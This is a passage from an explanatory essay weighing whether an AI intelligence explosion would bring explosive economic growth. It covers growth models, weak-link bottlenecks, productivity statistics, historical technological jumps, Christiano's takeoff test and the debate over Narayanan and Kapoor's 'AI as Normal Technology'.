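These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but not how much it speeds up AI progress. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because employees also use Claude for the other 74%, or smaller because they have to check its work. The amount of code is an even less reliable measure, since a program can be longer without being better.

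The evidence that progress has sped up is more modest. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. In November, METR reported a 1.9-fold acceleration at the company, which is close to a doubling. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers all companies, rose steadily by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

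AI could be contributing to research even if the index is rising at a steady rate. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI's help may be part of the reason progress hasn't slowed. One company can also speed up without changing the trend for the world's best model. But if the whole field were already making years of progress in months, the index should have started to rise faster.

### How long it would take to notice

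Acceleration is hard to recognise at first because discoveries come at irregular intervals. Two breakthroughs in a month could mean research is speeding up, or they could be luck. Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would need to tell the difference. This observer knows how fast progress was at the start, sees every improvement as it happens, and knows how much each one would speed up the next if there were an explosion. The observer must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

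The table uses Chan and colleagues' central values. The last two columns are averages for the case in which progress really is accelerating.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements the observer must see | Months until the verdict | Months left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer has many intervals to compare when improvements are small and frequent. If progress comes in doublings, each one speeds up research by only about 31%, and random variation can easily hide a change of that size in the first few intervals. By the time the observer has seen nine doublings, research is already more than ten times as fast as at the start.

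A real observer would need longer. Governments and outside researchers often see new models and published results months after the work that produced them, and some results turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI system and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. An outsider also doesn't know the exact starting pace. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that this uncertainty alone would multiply the number of improvements needed by about 1.6. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a very weak acceleration looks almost the same as steady growth.

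In the model, even someone who knew that an explosion had begun could not predict precisely when software would reach infinity. If progress came in doublings, software would have a 90% chance of getting there between about 10 and 32 months after the start. A government that needed twelve months to prepare, and wanted a 95% chance of being ready in time, would have to begin while software still took at least 5.6 months to double. Chan and colleagues' starting doubling time is 4.5 months, so that government would have to begin before AI had taken over all of the research.

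## Whether faster AI progress would mean a faster economy

AI software could improve a thousandfold in a year and still leave most of the economy largely unchanged, because better software doesn't by itself build houses or finish drug trials. An intelligence explosion would be as significant as the transitions to farming and industry only if it also changed the world outside AI labs. Forecasts of its effect range from almost no extra growth to infinite output before 2060, mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much work machines will take over and how soon.

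Tom Davidson described the high end of this range in a 2021 summary for Open Philanthropy. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. If growth were ten times as fast, at 30% a year, a change of that size would take seven years. The mobile phone's development from a $10,000 novelty to billions of smartphones, which took almost 40 years, would take about four.

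### Why standard growth models predict an explosion

Davidson imagines someone giving a billion laptops to the workers who would benefit most, which raises output. But after ten billion laptops, another billion would add very little, because nobody would be free to use them. If the same person could also make AI systems that use a laptop as well as people do, there would be no shortage of users, and each new batch of laptops could be as useful as the last.

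Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put this into an equation that uses r, the returns to research effort. For the whole American economy r is only about 0.32, because ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose the economy doubles its output and uses the extra money to double both its machines and its research. With r at 0.32, doubling research eventually raises technology by about 25%. What happens next depends on how much the extra machines add:

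- Today, machines and buildings earn about 40% of income. Doubling them while the number of workers stays the same raises output by about a third. Together with better technology, output rises by about 67%, which is too little to pay for another doubling.
- If machines can do all the work, doubling them is like doubling the workforce as well, so output doubles. With better technology, it rises 2.5-fold. The next doubling is easier to pay for than the last, and growth accelerates.

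Explosive economic growth therefore depends mainly on the assumption that machines can replace people in nearly every task. It could happen even if ideas kept getting harder to find. An explosion in software alone needs an r above 1 because the number of chips is fixed, but in the whole economy the machines multiply too, so a much lower r is enough. Even if doubling all the machines raised output by only 61%, because land or minerals were scarce, growth would still be just about fast enough to sustain itself.

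Davidson says that to cause explosive growth, AI would have to be able to run factories, start businesses and do cutting-edge research. If it could automate only research, or only the production of goods and services, the models give explosive growth for some realistic parameter values but not others.

### How much a few slow tasks hold back the rest

A partly automated business faces the same limit as a partly automated research project. If a building firm spends 95 days of each 100-day job on design and paperwork and 5 on installation, an AI that does the design and paperwork instantly makes the firm at most 20 times as fast.

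The firm might not get even the 20-fold gain. If the installers were already busy every day, the firm would finish each job sooner but complete no more jobs in a year. To complete 20 times as many, it would have to retrain its office staff as installers.

In a whole economy, people can also use more of what has become cheap. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, people need everything in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is 0.5, people respond to a 10% fall in a task's relative price by using about 5% more of it relative to other tasks. If σ is 1 or more, no single task is essential. The table shows how much total output rises when 95% of tasks become instant and free.

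| σ | Gain if workers stay in the other 5% as before | Gain if freed workers and equipment move into the other 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.75 | 8,000 times | 160,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The middle column uses a formula from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), and the last column uses one from Erdil and Besiroglu. Much of the apparent disagreement is about whether workers can change occupations, such as whether accountants can become electricians. Most accountants can't do that within a few years, but over a generation new workers can choose different jobs.

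The growth rate also depends on how long the rise takes. A 72-fold rise over 30 years is growth of about 15% a year, and a 3.6-fold rise is about 4.4%. Neither reaches 30%, even though machines would be doing 95% of today's tasks.

Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer calculates almost instantly, and then someone has to decide what to calculate next. Software accounts for only about 2% of American output, so on Jones and Tonetti's figures an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2% richer if σ were 0.5.

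Their calculation for office work is more relevant to AI. Suppose AI did all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer, and in unlimited amounts. They put this work at about a third of the economy. With a σ of 0.3, their preferred value, output would rise by just under a fifth. If the freed workers and equipment all moved into other work, the gain would be nearly 80%. Spread over ten years, the larger gain would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary but still far short of explosive.

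Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had earlier shown how an economy can automate almost everything and still grow slowly. As a task gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements add less to growth. Farming, for example, once employed most Americans and is now about 1% of the economy, so doubling its productivity again would barely affect national growth. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is 0.5% a year, far slower than growth today.

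The weak-links argument fits the past well, but its numbers are shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how much of the economy machines had already taken over, a step they call "heroic". They conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is double the true pace, that figure drops to 0.1.

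The list of weak links could also shrink. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will keep for decades include rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night. A good enough robot could do the first, but it is less clear whether anyone would want one to do the second. Today's share of office work may therefore not be a permanent limit. An intelligence explosion might bring such robots sooner, though they would still have to be built.

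### Robots that build robots

Robots would matter most if they could make more robots. A welding robot is expensive largely because people have to be paid to mine the ore, drive the lorries, run the steelworks and assemble the parts. When robots take over those jobs, the cost of a robot falls towards the cost of energy, raw materials and wear on other robots. Businesses can then afford more robots, which can build the next mines and factories.

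How fast such an economy could grow depends on a simple sum:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

In Jones and Tonetti's round figures, the present American economy invests 20% of its output, has $2.50 of machines and buildings for each dollar of yearly output, and loses 5% of those machines and buildings to wear each year. Each dollar of machines and buildings therefore produces $0.40 of output a year. A fully automated economy with the same figures and no better technology would grow by 20% × 0.4 − 5%, or 3% a year. To grow by 30%, it would need $1.75 of yearly output from each dollar of machines, more than four times as much as now. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that not only replace workers but also are cheap compared with what they produce, or keep getting better.

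Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could make the economy grow faster. They estimated that in 2023 the computing needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000. If AI workers at that price were as productive as the average American worker, the economy could grow by 30% a year while investing about a fifth of its output, even without new technology.

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. At the upper end of the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu use, each AI worker would cost ten times as much, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would offset that tenfold increase in about eight years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial welding robot cost around $100,000 at the time.

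Robin Hanson expects much faster growth still. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that only a shortage of workers now keeps factories from doubling their physical capital within a few weeks or months. With substitutes for nearly all workers, he thinks the economy could double every month or so. He expects this to happen before any intelligence explosion, which he thinks would need machines at least as smart as people.

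A factory may well turn out goods worth as much as itself within months, but most of that value comes from steel, chips and parts that other firms made. The doubling time of the whole supply chain must therefore be much longer, so Hanson's estimate of months is probably too short. The calculation that gives 3% is too pessimistic, though, because much of today's capital consists of houses and shops, which robots don't need.

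Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) includes a measure of how close the economy is to having robots make everything, including more robots. The measure is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to the owners of machines rather than to workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If robots did all the work, that share would be 100%. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly.

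### Energy, experiments and regulation

Robots could build power stations as well as factories, so a shortage of construction workers would no longer limit the energy supply. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, it would equal 1% of that sunlight after about 16 years and all of it after about 33. The energy supply would therefore not prevent explosive growth from starting, but it would end that growth within a few decades unless output needed less energy or people found more elsewhere.

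The damage could come much sooner. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) expect explosive growth to be catastrophic for the environment. They accept that AI could help people use resources more efficiently, but argue that when production becomes more efficient, people usually make and buy more instead of using fewer resources.

Experiments are harder to speed up. More robots can run more experiments at once, but a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years. Better theories could make some of these trials unnecessary. Davidson rightly considers slow experiments and raw materials among the strongest objections to explosive growth, since more workers would not make a five-year trial finish sooner.

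Governments could also deliberately create weak links by barring AI from certain work, for example by requiring doctors or judges to be human. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth, because the gains would be enormous and countries that refused them would fall behind. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, than nuclear power, which regulation held back. They also cite the bans Britain used to protect its industrial secrets. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Britain gave up the bans.

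This history shows that a country struggles to keep a profitable technology from other countries, but not that it would fail to keep one out of its own hospitals and courts. Strict rules everywhere are unlikely, but rules that delay a few essential kinds of work by ten years are easy to imagine. An economy growing 30% a year would become almost 14 times as large in that time.

An intelligence explosion would not be enough for explosive growth, because the economy would also need cheap robots, factories to make them and permission to use them. Better AI could help with the first two, and a richer economy could pay for more chips, another feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues include in their models. But all of this can happen only as fast as things can be built, which is one reason to expect years between a sudden rise in AI's abilities and a comparable rise in output.

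### Forecasts from 0.1 points to infinity

Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate. He used Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small cost savings. According to International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), he applied it to limit AI's total effect by the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can do. The calculation has three steps:

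1. AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use in about 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of the economy.
2. In those tasks it would save about 27% of labour costs, or about 14% of total costs.
3. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of about 0.7% over the whole decade, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

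The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the result depends on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replaced some of them and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. If AI halved the cost of a third of the economy, the same method would give about 1.5 percentage points a year. Acemoglu relied on studies of early chatbots helping with particular tasks, so his estimate applies to that technology and not to an AI that does its own research.

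Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues at its historical pace, American growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the growth figure for 2040 to 13%.

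*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the wider disagreement largely to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI optimists do. O'Neill and colleagues give another reason, which is that AI researchers usually expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists model existing systems. If so, many of the low and high forecasts are compatible, because they assume different AI capabilities.

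Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at around 25% and the chance of stagnating growth at around 40%. Much of his doubt was about whether human-level AI would arrive in time. That doubt has since shrunk. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Davidson's other doubts, about bottlenecks and slow experiments, depend much less on how capable AI becomes.

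Even AI researchers expect a delay. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that this would happen within thirty years.

Growth figures would also miss some of AI's effects. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more to people than extra output. Jones adds that weak links delay AI's benefits but can hasten its harm, because an attacker may have to break only one, such as the financial system.

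### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked what the statistics would look like if an explosion were approaching. He identified the main question as how easily information technology can replace other inputs, and concluded from several tests that a singularity was not near. In a 2021 version, he used six tests and reached the same conclusion.

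The tests come from the growth models. If machines are replacing workers, productivity should grow faster, and the owners of machines should receive a rising share of income, eventually all of it. Computers and software should make up a growing share of those machines.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates this exercise every month for the United States. It kept three of Nordhaus's six tests and added others, including interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. These were the results for the twelve indicators on 1 July 2026:

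| Evidence of an approaching explosion | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; capital's share of the cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

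The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation. Measures of economic growth have not changed, and the indicators that have changed mostly describe what companies own and who receives the income.

The "strong" evidence is also weaker than the word suggests. The researchers compare each indicator with the range they would expect if it had stayed around its 2010 level. An indicator in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong. Both of the strong indicators were already rising before 2019 and have continued to rise. Two or three of the twelve indicators would land in the top fifth by chance. Six did, but several measure the same boom in computing, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

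A flat indicator can also mislead, because in the main version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share of income hardly changes. Nordhaus's tests would probably detect an explosion that had already begun to affect output, but they could miss a slow one in its early stages.

### What growth and productivity show so far

American productivity growth has recently recovered from about 1.5% to about 2.2% a year. Syverson (2026) doubts that AI alone started the recovery, because it began when companies were still investing little in AI. More people were also changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic. But AI could be contributing now.

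Syverson looked for AI's effect by comparing industries. Those that used AI most in 2025 had generally increased their contribution to productivity growth by more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, which improved a great deal while using little AI. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, but Syverson admits there is no good reason to leave it out.

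Productivity statistics could be understating AI's effect. Suppose a company pays fifty employees to reorganise its work around AI. Statisticians would count an office built by those employees as output, but they don't count the reorganisation, so the company's measured productivity falls. Years later, the new way of working raises output, and the company looks more productive than it is because statisticians never counted the earlier investment. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two colleagues found that for earlier technologies the understatement could last more than a decade and add up to over 10%.

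An error of 10% built up over ten years is about one percentage point a year. That could hide a boom like the one from 1995 to 2004, but not growth of 30% a year. The figures to late 2026 therefore rule out AI already causing explosive growth, but they don't show whether it is adding half a percentage point a year or nothing.

They are also hard to reconcile with the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two futures, in which growth should already be above 4% a year. That simulation puts growth above 6% in 2030, so if growth is still near 2% then, the simulation will clearly have been wrong, at least about the timing. The slower future is much harder to test, because in that simulation growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not the economy eventually automates everything.

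## What it means to say that technological change is continuous

Weak growth figures fit the continuity thesis, but people who call change "continuous" can mean three different things:

- Change is smooth. It has no jumps, and each year grows out of the last.
- Change is slow. Even important inventions take decades to alter how people live.
- Change is ordinary. Existing laws, firms and governments can absorb it.

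Change can be continuous without being slow or ordinary. In early 2020 the number of Covid-19 cases in many cities doubled about every three days. The growth was continuous, because each infected person had caught the virus from another. But at that pace 100 cases become 100,000 in a month, and some hospitals that had coped with flu every winter ran out of beds.

AI could follow a similar course. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

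### Paul Christiano's test for a gradual transition

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell a gradual AI transition from a sudden one. The transition is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Growth can be "gradual" in this sense and still be extraordinarily fast. To double in four years, an economy has to grow by about 19% a year. The world economy has never sustained much more than 5% for long, and at 5% it doubles in about 14 years. Suppose successive doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 year. This would easily pass Christiano's test, yet output would rise 32-fold in 31 years, an increase that took the real world economy more than a century.

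Christiano expected a gradual transition because people can usually build a worse but still useful version of an invention first. If AI that doubles output every year is coming, AI that raises growth to 50% a year should arrive some years earlier. The best counterargument he knew of was that chimpanzees can't do science at all, rather than being slightly worse at it than humans. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful.

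The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of past world output. Industrialization counts as gradual. The clearest failure is the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, because output had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, probably also fails. The ancient figures are very rough, but they illustrate how a change can be abrupt compared with everything before it yet still too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice.

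A smooth process can also fail the test, because steady growth in AI doesn't guarantee steady growth in the whole economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.2% of the size of the rest and quadruples every year, while the rest doesn't grow. Total output then rises by 0.6%, 2.4%, 9.3%, 34% and 102% in successive years. It doubles in the fifth year after rising by only about 51% over the first four. Shortages of chips or power would probably slow the AI part down before then.

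### How often technologies have jumped

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts searched history for technologies that had progressed in sudden jumps. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, some in response to a bounty. They then looked for a measure of each candidate that had a historical record, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

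The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at that rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough, in their judgement, for the new value to stand out.

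They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 large ones. Only 14 were both large and robust. Those came from ten events:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
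| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
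| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* classes 12 technologies from a separate list of 50 as big discontinuities. If a third of those 12 met AI Impacts' stricter standard, they would make up 8% of the list.

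In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that some of the jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly about as fast as the ocean liners of a few years later, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes got faster for the next 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When a plane first had the range to cross, it did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone following both the speed and the range of planes could have predicted this jump.

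AI research might have a threshold like this. As long as AI systems need constant supervision, improving them may barely affect a laboratory's pace, but the pace could increase suddenly once the systems no longer need supervision.

Jumps were also more common in features that weren't the main purpose of the technology, such as the size of a ship. Two such jumps did little to change the world. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could shoot shells 25 miles into the air, but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

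Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin didn't make American deaths from syphilis fall suddenly below their trend, because earlier treatments were already improving quickly. After the printing press, the main change in western European book production was that it doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. The researchers also found no jump of more than ten years in image recognition or computer chess. Their results support the claim that technology usually improves smoothly, but they also show that how smoothly a technology improves has little to do with how important it is.

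Whether something counts as a jump can depend on which curve people expected. British warships had been growing along something close to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, not 400. The curve reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can make real breaks disappear by choosing a convenient measure and time window. Such choices can also create apparent breaks, so a claim in either direction means little unless its author chose the measure before seeing the result.

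### The premises of "AI as Normal Technology"

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. By "normal" they don't mean trivial, since they count electricity as a normal technology. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said that AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolutions. The argument has five main premises:

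1. **AI affects the world in stages.** Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations gradually change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits.
2. **People adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly.** Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still used statistical techniques that were decades old. One newer tool, for predicting sepsis, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
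3. **Products have to learn from the real world.** The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads.
4. **Having access to AI is different from relying on it.** In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.
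5. **People move to work that machines can't do.** As a task becomes cheap to automate, it loses value, and people find other tasks. AI is therefore unlikely to take over a large part of the economy all at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies.

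The premises are good reasons to expect slow change, but weaker reasons to think AI will take as long as electricity did. AI might help a company redesign its work, write the software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't help a factory owner decide where to put the machines. New buildings, laws and trust would still take time, but nobody knows how much of the delay comes from them and how much from planning that AI could speed up.

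### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, the blogger oliviahelens argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is normal technology. She grants that the view she is replying to is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and slow effects on jobs don't rule that out. Her objection is logically right, but it doesn't show that AI will have such an effect.

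In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson writes that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay places AI in the same line as electricity, the car and the internet. He found their framework useful for thinking about the economy but was not convinced by their views on safety. It makes sense to judge the two separately, because a hospital may need years to adopt AI safely, while a criminal can use it to attack the hospital without having to reorganise anything.

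They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse never relied on slow diffusion. It relies on resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They argue that nonproliferation, or trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, fails completely if its one barrier fails. They also warn that governments must invest heavily in resilience or have to take more extreme measures later. Their "ordinary" is therefore partly a recommendation, since AI could overwhelm institutions that make no effort to prepare.

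The word "normal" causes some of the disagreement. A favourable review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, predicts that readers will misinterpret the word and adds that the argument doesn't cover laws against harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

### What they made of events in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in Seoul in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. This seems more cautious than the 2025 essay, in which even arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods would not change the conclusion.

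He said he was not worried about this possibility. A company might announce that its AI had built a successor when the AI had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked. He expects AI to improve most where a computer can check the result, and he considers creativity especially hard to check. Even a very capable AI would have to wait for clinical trials and other slow work outside the laboratory.

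Narayanan also presented measurements of reliability, which includes whether an AI system gives consistent results and detects its own mistakes. Over about two years, the accuracy of models from three leading companies rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. He gave the example of an AI system that succeeds at 70% of tasks. A company can rely on it for those tasks if they are always the same ones, but if it might fail at any task, someone has to check all of its work.

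Programmers have taken up AI faster than most workers, yet Narayanan said that even their industry had hardly begun to reorganise around it. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the finished product. If AI made coding instant but didn't take over any of these other tasks, an engineer would be at most 1.5 times as productive. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will take them over too.

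According to *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of their work, they reported in August, based on two case studies, that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. This is evidence against an imminent intelligence explosion, but two cases are very few, and the finding doesn't rule out that agents could do such research later.

### David Edgerton and the technologies people keep using

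The historian David Edgerton makes a broader case for continuity in *The Shock of the Old* (2006). He argues that historians of technology write too much about inventions and too little about what people use. They tend to date a technology by its invention, although its use may peak decades later, and they neglect old technologies that remain essential.

The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 relied on more than 600,000 horses, although jet aircraft had already flown. Around 2000, factories made more than twice as many bicycles as cars. Edgerton also argues that a new technology's value depends on how much better it is than the alternatives, so a railway matters less if a canal could have carried the same goods for slightly more money.

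This is a strong objection to lists of milestones, which record when something first appeared but not how many people used it. It is also a reason to doubt that an impressive AI demonstration has changed the world. But old technologies can survive rapid change. Armies still used horses in 1941, four years before nuclear weapons appeared, and people may still use old technologies such as bicycles during an intelligence explosion.

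### An observer in Manchester in 1800

Manchester grew from about 25,000 people in the early 1770s to about 75,000 in 1801, or nearly 4% a year on average. Each year the town added a few more houses and perhaps another cotton mill. Edmund Cartwright had patented a power loom in 1785, but in 1800 nearly all weavers still worked by hand. An observer living there then might reasonably have said that nothing sudden was happening.

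That would have been true but a poor guide to the next fifty years. Manchester had more than 300,000 people by 1851. The number of handloom weavers in British cotton kept rising until the 1820s, when there were about 240,000, as Edgerton would expect of an old technology. By 1850, within the lifetime of a boy who learned the trade in 1800, there were fewer than 50,000.

Existing institutions didn't handle the change well either. In 1800 Manchester had no member of Parliament, and a manorial court still handled part of its local government. In 1819 cavalry charged a crowd demanding parliamentary reform there, killing more than a dozen people. Manchester got its own members of Parliament in 1832, Britain appointed its first professional factory inspectors in 1833, and the town got an elected council in 1838. British institutions did adapt, but it took more than thirty years and they had to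 change a great deal.

The observer still had good reason to be cautious, because rapid growth does not always last. Leiden, in the Netherlands, was one of Europe's great cloth towns in the 1660s, with more than 60,000 people, but by 1800 it had about half as many. Someone living there in 1660 would also have seen years of steady growth, and would have been wrong to forecast a permanent transformation.

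Someone who sees only small yearly changes can't tell Manchester from Leiden, or steady growth from the early part of an acceleration. An observer who compared longer periods, such as the growth in coal use since 1750 and in the fifty years before, could have told that growth was speeding up, though not that it would continue.

### What would count against the thesis

If world output doubled within a year with no four-year doubling before it, that would be evidence against the claim that change is smooth, but not proof, because steady growth in AI could have the same effect. A single AI system far above the previous trend would be evidence that progress in AI itself is not smooth. For example, a system that beat the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 40 points would represent nearly three years of progress at once, at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

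World economic growth above 10% a year for several years would be strong evidence that change is no longer slow, and so would a large industry finishing its reorganisation around AI within five years. Narayanan expects such reorganisation to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, so software companies could provide an early test. If by 2031 most of them produced as much software as they do now with a small fraction of their present staff, it would be hard to argue that AI was spreading as slowly as electricity did.

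Evidence about whether change is ordinary has to come from institutions. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests watching whether audits and incident reports reduce harm or harm grows faster than oversight. He also asks whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years or become overwhelmed within months. He argues that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, from writing to the internet, by developing new norms and institutions. But change is not ordinary if people have to replace their institutions to cope with it, as they did in Manchester.

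Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that would reveal whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They don't accept benchmark scores as evidence of economic effects, because a model can pass an exam without being useful at work. This is reasonable, but the decisive evidence will therefore come late. Under Christiano's definition, the first one-year doubling of world output could begin as soon as the four-year doubling ends, so a government that waited for the four-year doubling to end before preparing might have no time left.

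## What would make one transition the most significant

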